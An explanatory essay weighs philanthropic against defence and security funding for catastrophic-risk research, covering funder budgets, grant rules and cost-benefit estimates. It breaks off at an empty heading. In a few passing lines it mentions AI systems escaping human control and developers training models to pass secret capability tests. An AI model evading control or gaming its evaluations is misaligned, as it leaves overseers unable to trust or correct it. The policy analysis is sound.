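# Who should pay for research on catastrophic risk: philanthropists or defence and security budgets

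## Catastrophic-risk research and the kinds of money that pay for it

Research on global catastrophic risk is the study of events that could severely harm human civilisation worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered virus, a large asteroid impact and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A small group of private donors has paid for much of the work that treats these dangers as one field. Governments have far larger research budgets, and in the United States the military spends about half of the federal total. Researchers and donors disagree about whether governments should fund more of the work, and whether that money should come from military budgets.

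An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), a charity evaluator's notes of an interview with a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, records that some people used "global catastrophic risk" more loosely, applying it even to financial crises. Very few public bodies fund the field in the strict sense, though every finance ministry does if financial crises count.

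### What the researchers do

Much of the work is estimating how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what would make it less likely. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and two colleagues built a detailed model of the probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their estimates for a single year ranged over several orders of magnitude, according to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), in part because nobody knows how likely people are to act on a false alarm. Astronomers survey the sky for large objects whose orbits cross the Earth's, and Baum counted the risk of an asteroid impact, which is low, among the few that researchers can quantify with confidence.

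Work on engineered pandemics is often closer to product design. One example is software that compares orders for synthetic DNA with the genes of dangerous pathogens, so that the manufacturer can refuse a suspicious customer. In AI, researchers look for ways to tell whether a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Some research applies to all the risks, such as studies of whether the next dollar should go to grain stores, bunkers or preventing one particular disaster.

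Research on catastrophic risk was a very small field in 2013. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief review by a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, named seven organisations that worked on catastrophic risk in general, and put the total budget of such groups at a few million dollars a year. The two largest, with about $1.1 million a year each, were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which employed the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. The Oxford institute's counterpart in Cambridge had one employee, whom the two shared.

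Shulman told GiveWell that academic grants were reliable enough to keep the Oxford institute running, but that they often required it to shift its work towards the funders' interests. This is agenda steering, a funder's influence on which questions researchers ask, even when it does not affect their answers. Shulman also saw no major philanthropist who gave to the field mainly for the sake of future generations.

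Such philanthropists soon appeared, most of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Two arguments brought its donors to catastrophic risk. The first is that preventing a global disaster benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so no single government or firm gains enough to pay for much prevention, which may leave good opportunities for donors. The second rests on the value of the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the gap between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the gap between peace and the 99 percent war, because extinction also removes all later generations. Open Philanthropy noted that a donor can accept the first argument without the second. Shulman thought that many effective altruists already cared about the long-run future in 2013 but lacked a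 trusted recommendation of where to give. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, went on to fill that gap and is now called Coefficient Giving. Much of the resulting money is community funding, meaning that it comes from donors and grantmakers in the same social and intellectual circle as the researchers they fund.

### Who decides, and by what rules

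At a large foundation, salaried staff choose the grants within limits the donors set. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 70 people working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research. When it takes applications, it decides within six weeks on career-change grants and within three months on grants for training programmes and events. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, does not answer most unsolicited proposals. Staff at such foundations choose grants by judging how much each will reduce the risk. Grantees report as the grant letter requires, but the foundation does not have to explain its decisions to the public.

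Small funds do the same with fewer people. The Long-Term Future Fund has typically made 100 to 200 grants a year of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects, with part-time staff equivalent to about one full-time post. Such thin staffing is a weakness. The fund has posted no grant updates since early 2024, and applicants may wait while it changes its leadership. Manifund uses regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to other people who choose the grants. It publishes everything and can pay within days.

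Individual donors can give without anyone's agreement and stop at any time, but some choose to follow a set procedure. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where part-time evaluators recommend grants in yearly rounds. His own priorities are public and include off-switches for AI and speed limits on its development. Other donors use advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving strategies for people who can give at least $1 million a year.

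Companies pay mostly for research by their own employees. Managers choose the projects, considering the firm's products as well as safety, and can end a project or keep its results private. Company wealth also reaches outside researchers through charity. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's team that makes grants on AI risks. Shareholders in Anthropic, a rival company, are another likely source of donations.

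A civil science agency, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), is a public funder of research with no military or intelligence task. Other scientists have a large say in what it funds. An experienced grant reviewer describes the system in Homeland Security News Wire's *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding*. Outside experts and then agency officials assess whether the study design can answer the question, whether the applicants have the skill and support to carry it out, and how much the result would matter. The space agency NASA also screens panel members for conflicts of interest, according to Koeppel's *When science answers to politics* (2026). This process is slow and labour-intensive. The NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, fewer than one in five, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows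 grant funds to pay for it*, and the agency estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work.

Those rules are now in dispute. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed that senior political appointees review federal grants for their fit with the president's priorities, and that officials have more freedom to end grants already under way. According to Associated Press' *White House moves to give political appointees more power over federal grants* (2026), the official reason is accountability for public money, but scientists object that people without relevant expertise would control research. The NSF had planned to align its own process with the proposal but dropped the plan for the time being by mid-November, as van Deelen reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). If the reason for recommending civil agencies is that scientists choose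 the grants there, the recommendation relies on an arrangement that the government is trying to change.

Defence and security agencies publish calls that describe a military or intelligence need, and they judge proposals on technical merit and on their use to the agency's mission. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) draws on 7,187 documents from US defence grant calls issued between 2007 and 2023, and finds that even calls for basic research pointed applicants towards military uses. For example, an Army call for research on laser sensing mentioned the targeting of artillery. The researchers chose documents for close reading and did not count how often this happens, and the agencies may have funded different work from what they asked for.

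Security agencies and catastrophic-risk researchers can need the same research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for a forecasting tournament to improve predictions of geopolitical events. Shulman thought the tournament's techniques could also improve estimates of catastrophic risk.

### Grants, contracts and the military's categories

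Researchers' obligations to a public funder depend heavily on the legal form of the award. A grant supports work that the researcher proposes, while a contract buys work that the funder has specified. Under *Title 31* of the U.S. Code, an agency must use a contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit. It must use a grant when it wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be involved, it must use a cooperative agreement.

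Grants and contracts differ greatly in practice. Under a grant, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Grants vs Contracts*, the money arrives in an annual lump sum. The researcher must make a diligent effort and report once a year, but can adapt the project. A contract ties payment to deliverables and milestones, requires frequent reports and leaves little room to change the scope or budget. It also exposes the university to more risk. According to WashU's *What is a Federal Contract?*, a university that signs a federal contract must perform the work even if the lead researcher leaves, and it needs the contracting officer's approval before it subcontracts any part. If a team modelling harvests after a nuclear war discovers that fisheries matter more than wheat, it can probably shift its work to fisheries under a grant, but under a contract for a wheat model it must still deliver that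 model.

Defence agencies use both forms, so military money does not always come with a contract, or with secrecy. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, promises in its policy statement *Fundamental research* that awards for such research will carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements.

The US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, sorts its research and development into eight numbered categories, two of which matter most for university research. Category 6.1, basic research, is systematic study of fundamental phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", according to the official definition reproduced in the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022). The definition also limits 6.1 to fields "related to long-term national security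 needs". Category 6.2, applied research, covers work on ways to meet a recognised and specific need, but not the development of a particular system. A general study of how aerosols move through air could fall under 6.1, and a study of how to detect a released pathogen on a military base under 6.2. The later categories run from technology demonstrations through prototypes to upgrades of equipment already in service.

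Most of the money goes to those later categories. The first three together, which the department calls its science and technology budget, made up 13 percent of defence research and development funding in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### Orders of magnitude

The table below compares the funding sources. The figures for private funding come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of them are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The defence figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The range for the NSF is inferred from two summaries of the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the request at between $3 billion and $4 billion, and Harvard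 University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports a cut of 54.7 percent.

| Type of funder | Example | Yearly sum | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundation | Coefficient Giving | $400 million (2025); $1 billion expected (2026) | AI safety; for 2025, published grants only |
| Individual donors with an adviser | Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (2025); $350 million expected (2026) | AI safety money that Longview directs; 2026 projected from the first half-year |
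| Individual donor | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (2025); $30 million expected (2026) | All the fund's grants, most of them on AI risk |
| Small fund | Manifund | $6 million (2025); $6 million expected (2026) | AI safety grants |
| Company-linked foundation | OpenAI Foundation | none (2025); $250 million expected (2026) | Rough estimate of AI safety grants |
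| Civil science agency | National Science Foundation | about $7–9 billion (fiscal 2026) | The whole budget, all sciences |
| Defence department, 6.1 | US Department of Defense | $2.4 billion (fiscal 2026) | All basic research, any subject |
| Defence department, 6.2 | US Department of Defense | $7.9 billion (fiscal 2026) | All applied research, any subject |

The private rows cover funding for AI risk and leave out almost all biosecurity and nuclear grants. The public rows cover everything from materials science to medicine, and only an unknown and probably small part of that bears on global catastrophe. The table therefore shows how much money each kind of funder could draw on, but not how much each now spends on the same problem. It also omits what AI companies spend on in-house safety research.

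The private funders in the bulletin together expect to give about $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026, with some money counted twice. That is not far below what the Pentagon spends on basic research in all fields. The rest of the defence research budget is much larger than private giving, and it is growing. The administration has asked Congress to raise total defence research and development from $210 billion to $344 billion in fiscal year 2027, while cutting basic research by about 9 percent and applied research by more. Congress may refuse, as it has largely refused proposed cuts to NASA's science. But a researcher's prospects of getting defence money depend on how the total is divided among these categories, not just on its size.

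Deciding who should pay for research on global catastrophic risk involves three separate questions, though people often argue as if there were a single choice between donors and the Pentagon. The first is whether the public should pay for this research at all. The second is whether public money should come through the defence and security budget or through a civil science agency or some other public body. The third is what terms should apply, including whether the money is a grant or a contract, how freely researchers can publish, and who judges the proposals. Someone can want taxpayers to fund work on engineered pandemics and still want the military kept out of it, while someone else may not mind whose money it is so long as the researcher can publish an unwelcome result. Some arrangements combine public and private money, such as the British government's Alignment Project, which funds AI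 safety research. The terms matter for private money too, since a foundation that specifies every deliverable leaves a researcher less freedom than a defence agency that gives an open grant.

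## The argument that the public should pay

The usual case for taxpayers' money rests on the idea of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok use asteroid deflection as the example in their economics textbook, as a post from the Hoover Institution recounts. A spacecraft that pushes an asteroid off course saves the people who refused to contribute along with those who paid. Applied to global catastrophic risk, the argument runs as follows:

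1. Protection from a global catastrophe benefits everyone, and one person's safety does not use up another's.
2. Nobody can withhold the protection from people who did not pay.
3. People who consider only their own benefit will therefore pay little, and hope that others pay.
4. A government can make everyone contribute through taxes.
5. So governments should pay for protection, including research, wherever it is worth more than it costs.

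Published research fits the first two premises well, since anyone can use a new method for testing AI systems. A bunker fits them badly, since its owners can keep other people out. The third premise does not hold for altruists, who count benefits to strangers. If donors were purely self-interested, we would expect almost none of the private money that now goes to AI safety. But even generous donors have limited money, and they choose the causes that appeal to them.

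Taxes also solve only part of the problem, because governments, like individuals, can leave others to pay. Suppose five equal countries can buy protection in $1 billion programmes, starting with the most useful.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit to each country | Benefit to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Second | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
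| Third | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fourth | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

Together the countries should buy three programmes, which cost $3 billion and bring $10.5 billion in benefits. A country that counts only its own benefit would buy just one. It would prefer that a neighbour bought that one, so perhaps nobody does. Private citizens have even less reason to pay, because in a country of 60 million people the first programme is worth only $20 to each of them. If the five governments agree to split every bill equally, each pays $200 million per programme, and all of them gain from each of the first three. A country that received half of the total benefit would buy two programmes even without an agreement.

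### A sum that leaves out future generations

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley quantify the American case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much narrower definition of global catastrophe than the usual one.

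The argument's estimate of the danger comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

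Against this they set a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To price that reduction they use the value of a statistical life, which government agencies derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure is $11.8 million. The sum then goes like this:

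- A 0.1-point cut in the chance of catastrophe, times the 5/9 of humanity that would die, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, they are worth $646 billion.

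The package passes a cost-benefit test even if only Americans now alive count, since they would receive about 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion.

This calculation uses the 0.1 points, not the 17 percent, and the evidence for the 0.1 points is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. If it achieved half as much, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the package costs. It breaks even at about 0.062 points. At their best guess of 0.5 points, it is worth $3.2 trillion, eight times its cost, but nobody has data that could distinguish 0.5 points from 0.05.

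The estimate of total risk affects how plausible the required reduction is. If the danger is 1.85 percent per decade, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even, but it would have to remove about a third if the danger were a tenth as large.

### The average and the last dollar

A spending package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its parts would fail, so the analysis should test each additional dollar. Of the $319.6 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise before rounding up, about $300 billion is for pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI. On their cautious values, the AI money pays for itself if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. The pandemic money would need to reduce it by about 0.046 percentage points, some 15 percent of the pandemic risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade.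 The measures also overlap. In an example from the chapter, safer laboratory research and wastewater monitoring would each halve a 1 percent risk on their own, but whichever comes second removes only another quarter of a percentage point.

The reply is that the main calculation is deliberately cautious. It uses a low value of life and a high discount rate, and ignores every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. With a 0.5-point reduction, the $11.8 million value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, so weaker parts could also pass a cost-benefit test.

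For pandemics there is a better reply, which does not depend on guesses about unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year. This is slightly more than the pandemic measures cost, about $30 billion a year, even without counting the risk of extinction. Showing where spending should stop would take an estimate for each measure, which the chapter does not provide.

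The figures for AI are out of date. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, and their package would add up to $1 billion a year. Private funders now expect to give more than that in 2026, so the recommended sum is no longer enough by itself to show that AI safety research needs public money. The case for public funding now depends on what another $1 billion would achieve.

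The argument is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values a statistical life at roughly £2 million. On the cautious assumptions, the same 0.1-point reduction is worth only about $50 billion to Britain, far less than the $400 billion package would cost. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. On their conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. The situation is the same as in the five-country example, and it makes the case depend on international agreements, which are hard to reach even when every party would gain.

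### Why not argue from the future?

Shulman and Thornley share many donors' concern for future generations but do not want governments to base budgets on it. Many voters reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. The premise also justifies almost any sacrifice. A government that took it literally might raise taxes and cut pensions to build underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and voters would soon remove it from office.

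They also think little would be lost, because the measures that protect future generations most, such as AI safety research and pandemic monitoring, are largely the ones that save present lives cheaply, and each further dollar reduces existential risk less than the one before. The main exception is refuges for rebuilding civilisation, which would save few people now alive. To fund these, governments could count what citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

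The comparison is somewhat oversimplified, because someone can give weight to future generations without giving them unlimited weight, and can also consider what voters will accept. An appeal to their grandchildren may move elected politicians more than a discount rate. Shulman and Thornley can accept most of this, since they want advocates to make the moral case to the public and their restriction applies to what governments then fund.

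They overstate how familiar the cost-benefit test is. US agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, but a research budget is not a regulation. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a proposal to reform the process, notes that the White House office that reviews regulations does not examine how agencies set their agendas, and concludes that nobody applies the test to the decision to do nothing, which matters most for catastrophes.

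### Jones's calculation for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached much larger numbers for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. It should keep spending until the last dollar brings as much benefit through safety as it would through consumption. At that point,

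s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The term η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries low values. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption (about $10 million), the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

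The full model allows effectiveness to change as spending grows. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

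In another 33 percent of the runs, the right amount was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Making spending one-fifth as effective as in the baseline is enough to bring the right amount down to zero. The 65 percent reflects the ranges Jones chose, so it doesn't measure how likely it is that large spending is justified. For the effectiveness of safety spending, those ranges run from useless to nearly perfect, because there is no evidence to narrow them.

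One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than the Pentagon now spends on all its research and development. AI safety research could hardly absorb that much soon. But Jones's "mitigation" could include slower deployment or other costly precautions, and his benchmark for it is the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic, mostly through reduced economic activity. Jones does not distinguish taxpayers from donors in his model, so it gives a reason for society as a whole to spend more. The case for governments to spend more also depends on the public-goods argument.

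### Why governments pay so little

If the calculations are even roughly right, governments are failing to fund work that is worth more than it costs. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, suggested several reasons in his 2026 Giblin Lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, published by the Australian Treasury. People not yet born cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Countries hope that others will pay for safer laboratories. A company profits from a more capable AI model, while much of the benefit of a safety method goes to its rivals and the public. The probabilities are uncertain, so officials may underestimate them. And a politician who prevents a disaster has no visible result to show voters.

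Only some of Leigh's points favour public money. The point about companies is a good reason for the public to pay, because a government can fund safety research that no firm would find profitable. But the neglect of future people and the poor political return on prevention are faults of governments themselves, so they are equally good reasons to expect that the public won't pay. A foundation has no voters to please and may suffer less from these faults.

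In a paper quoted in the blog post *Disaster Bias*, the economist Andrew Healy compared records of natural disasters, government spending and elections. He found that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for prevention, although he estimated that an extra dollar spent on prevention reduced damage by $8.30. If voters overlook protection from ordinary natural disasters, they are unlikely to notice protection from a catastrophe that has never happened.

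Richard Posner, a US appeals judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, had made a similar diagnosis in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which he summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006). A once-in-a-century disaster will probably not strike during any one politician's term. Officials have more problems than they can attend to, so they ignore those below some threshold. Small countries wait for large ones to act, and large ones hesitate to reward them for waiting. Stone's *Anti-Prognostication* (2005) reports that the book also gave psychological causes, namely that false prophecies of doom have taught people to stop listening and that scientific vocabulary baffles them. In a talk reported in RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Posner used the term "imagination cost" to mean that such dangers seem too weird to take seriously.

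The attacks of September 2001 made terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easy to imagine, and US federal spending against it rose from $571 million in 2002, including a supplement, to more than $2 billion in 2003. These figures, from Posner's chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, suggest that the effort needed to imagine a danger can fall quickly.

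### Asteroids as a test

No asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history, so asteroid defence is a harder test of whether politicians will pay to prevent a rare disaster. When Posner wrote, NASA was spending only $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids, out of a budget of more than $10 billion.

Posner checked that sum by dividing annual spending by the loss a disaster would cause, which gives the probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. For a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, at $2 million per life, that probability was about 1 in 800 million per year. Scientists put the actual probability at about 1 in 250,000, roughly three thousand times higher. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) pointed out that the method compares total spending with total risk and ignores how much more spending would reduce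 the risk. If nothing could stop an asteroid, the right amount to spend would be zero. This is the last-dollar objection again, but Parson still found the case for spending more on asteroids persuasive.

The United States could also have justified paying more without partners. Parson gives an expected toll from all impacts of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the rarest and largest. Americans are between 4 and 5 percent of humanity, so at $7 million per life, their share of that loss was at least $300 million a year. Averting even a small fraction of it was worth more than $4 million.

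Congress eventually paid. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but NASA missed the deadline. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. NASA is now building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope to find dangerous asteroids, and in October NASA (2026) reported progress on its sunshade. Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren't New — But NASA's Budget Crisis Is* (2026) puts this year's funding for the telescope at $300 million, about 75 times what NASA once spent on mapping. It also reports, citing NASA's inspector general, that the telescope's cost has grown from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and that its launch has slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

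Congress has so far protected the money from large cuts proposed by the White House. For fiscal year 2026 the administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent. Congress instead cut it by 1 percent, in a spending bill that passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15 (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The bill covered several agencies, so the votes are weak evidence of support for asteroid work in particular. In April the administration again proposed a large cut, of 46 percent for 2027 (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*).

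So politicians do sometimes pay for work on rare disasters, although they funded asteroid tracking late and missed their own deadline. Asteroids may also be an unusually easy case. Astronomers can calculate the risk, no industry profits from leaving asteroids untracked, and a spacecraft brings contracts and jobs. Few of these advantages apply to AI or engineered viruses.

Donors had the first chance to pay for a space telescope to find asteroids. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit started by former astronauts and scientists, announced that it would build one, called Sentinel, with about $450 million in donations. The foundation did not raise the money, and NASA ended its agreement to help the project in 2015, after B612 missed its milestones. B612 later abandoned the telescope.

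The public-goods argument would predict this outcome, but this is a single case with other possible explanations. NASA scientists were already proposing a similar telescope, so donors could reasonably expect taxpayers to fund one. Sentinel would also have cost more than philanthropists then gave for catastrophic risk. A donor as large as Coefficient Giving could pay for a telescope like Sentinel today, though perhaps not at the $1.6 billion that the public version now costs.

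NASA, a civil agency, built up asteroid defence without a military mission to justify the expense. Its record supports spending public money on catastrophic risk, but gives no reason to take that money from the defence budget.

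## The case for using defence and security budgets

People who want defence and security budgets to pay for research on catastrophic risk need a reason beyond the general case for public money, and they have offered at least five. Each reason rests on a different premise, and a premise that holds for engineered viruses may not hold for asteroids or AI.

### The money is there

The simplest argument compares budgets. Lee, in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, sets about $800 billion a year of US military spending against about $100 million a year of AI safety spending worldwide, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. The argument runs:

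1. A government that spends 8,000 times as much on one risk as on another must believe that the first is 8,000 times larger.
2. The military risk to a country as powerful as the United States is no worse than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten.
3. The government must therefore believe that the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale is below 0.001 percent.
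4. In surveys, the median AI expert puts the chance at 5 to 12 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, at 2.1 percent.
5. So the government should spend far more on AI safety, unless it is almost certain that these people are wrong.

It would have to be very certain, because even a 1-in-2,000 chance that the true risk is 2 percent raises the expected risk to 0.001 percent.

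But a government can sensibly spend more on the smaller of two risks if money does more to reduce it. Lee replies that uncertainty about what works cannot justify so wide a gap. If there is a 50 percent chance that money works as well against AI risk as against military threats, its expected effect is at least half as large, and a factor of two hardly matters beside a factor of 8,000. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open what the money should buy. When critics asked, Lee suggested measures that don't require a defence ministry: paying AI companies to improve their security, funding university researchers, teaching the public, and saving money to compensate people if AI had to be shut down.

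The figures are also out of date. Private funders alone expect to give about $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026, which lowers the ratio to about 440 to 1. A few years ago, advocates could say that the Pentagon might quickly multiply the field's resources tenfold for only about $1 billion a year. Ten times the present sum is $18 billion, more than the $10.3 billion the Pentagon spends each year on all its basic and applied research. The Pentagon could still become a major funder, but this would now be a significant expense.

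Even if the money exists, Congress could give the same billion to the NSF, so the argument depends on legislators approving defence spending more readily than other spending. They may do so because, as one of Lee's critics argued, military spending rewards constituents and preserves the status quo. But the same critic doubted that AI safety spending served any political goal. If the critic is right, a new item for it might be hard to pass even inside a defence bill.

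### Preventing mass death is already the job

In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* (2022), Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, base their case on the duties that security agencies already have. They write that the country cannot defend itself against threats it does not understand, and cite a forecast by the US National Intelligence Council that lists runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as existential risks. They urged Congress to pass the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which called for a government-wide assessment of such risks and a review of the plans for keeping the government running through a disaster. Congress enacted a version of the act in the annual defence bill in December 2022 and assigned the assessment to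 the Department of Homeland Security.

That supports a defence research budget only indirectly, because Carson and Rogers wanted an assessment and a plan. They pointed out that the health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids and the State Department works on arms control, and complained that nobody coordinates these efforts. Coordination could improve without moving any agency's research.

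The argument works best for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. DTRA concentrates on nuclear weapons, does some work on biosecurity, and runs the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. People who want it to take up AI risk put its budget at about $3 billion a year and point to its long record of funding research. Its current mission already covers research on engineered pathogens used as weapons. AI fits that mission less well, though DTRA could begin with research on how AI might help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), a report that the State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI described advanced AI itself as creating new categories of risk similar to weapons of mass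 destruction. If officials accepted that, loss of control over AI would also fall within DTRA's mission.

Other defence analysts want the military to do less of this. Hudson Institute's *The Distracted Defense Department*, written under President Biden, criticises the administration for putting Covid-19 and climate change in the same category as China. It argues that the military will lose wars unless it concentrates on adversaries, who can think and change course. By that test, nuclear war and a deliberate pandemic are military problems, while an asteroid and a natural pandemic are not. An AI system that had escaped human control would count as an adversary because it could also adapt to its opponents' actions, but research to keep such systems from arising looks more like product safety than defence.

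Someone who accepts that a danger is existential may still want the money spent outside the military. In *No Security Without Climate Security*, Slaughter (2022) agreed with the director of the CIA that climate change is an existential threat. She wanted the defence establishment to take part in the response, but also wanted substantial funds moved from the military to agencies for domestic resilience and civil protection.

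In practice, a mandate covers what officials take seriously, and their view of AI has changed. In 2017, scientists who advise the US military called fears of an existential threat from AI "uninformed" (The Verge Today, *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat*). The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2026 gives AI far more prominence than the previous two did, according to Defense One (2026). But it describes AI mostly as something that makes other threats worse, and names China as the "most capable competitor". An agency can take that assessment seriously and conclude that its job is to build AI faster than China does.

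### Data and facilities that nobody else has

Governments hold information that no foundation can buy, such as nuclear weapon designs, records of false alarms in warning systems, and intelligence about foreign biological weapons. The false-alarm records might narrow the wide range of estimates for the risk of accidental nuclear war.

For AI, the clearest example is testing models' hacking ability. An executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified benchmarks of how well the most advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a commentary on the order. Developers may submit their models to national security agencies for up to 30 days before release. The NSA knows attack methods that academics do not, and it has good reason to keep the tests secret, because publishing them could teach attackers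 and would let developers train their models to pass.

Secrecy also makes the results less useful as science. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and meant to share it only with companies that chose to take part. Nobody outside that group can repeat the tests or check whether they measure what they should. When a company learns that its model failed, other researchers don't find out why.

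Most AI safety researchers are held back by a lack of powerful models and the computers to run them, not by a lack of secret government data. Companies own most of these models and computers. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announces a university research programme, run with the NSF, that is meant to get models, computing power and expertise from AI companies. Its rules exclude the national laboratories, where much of the government's classified research takes place, and require every project to be fundamental research. So the government's main offer to academics who study AI safety makes almost no use of its secret data. Access to such data is a stronger argument for defence funding of research on nuclear and biological risks.

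### Someone who can act on the results

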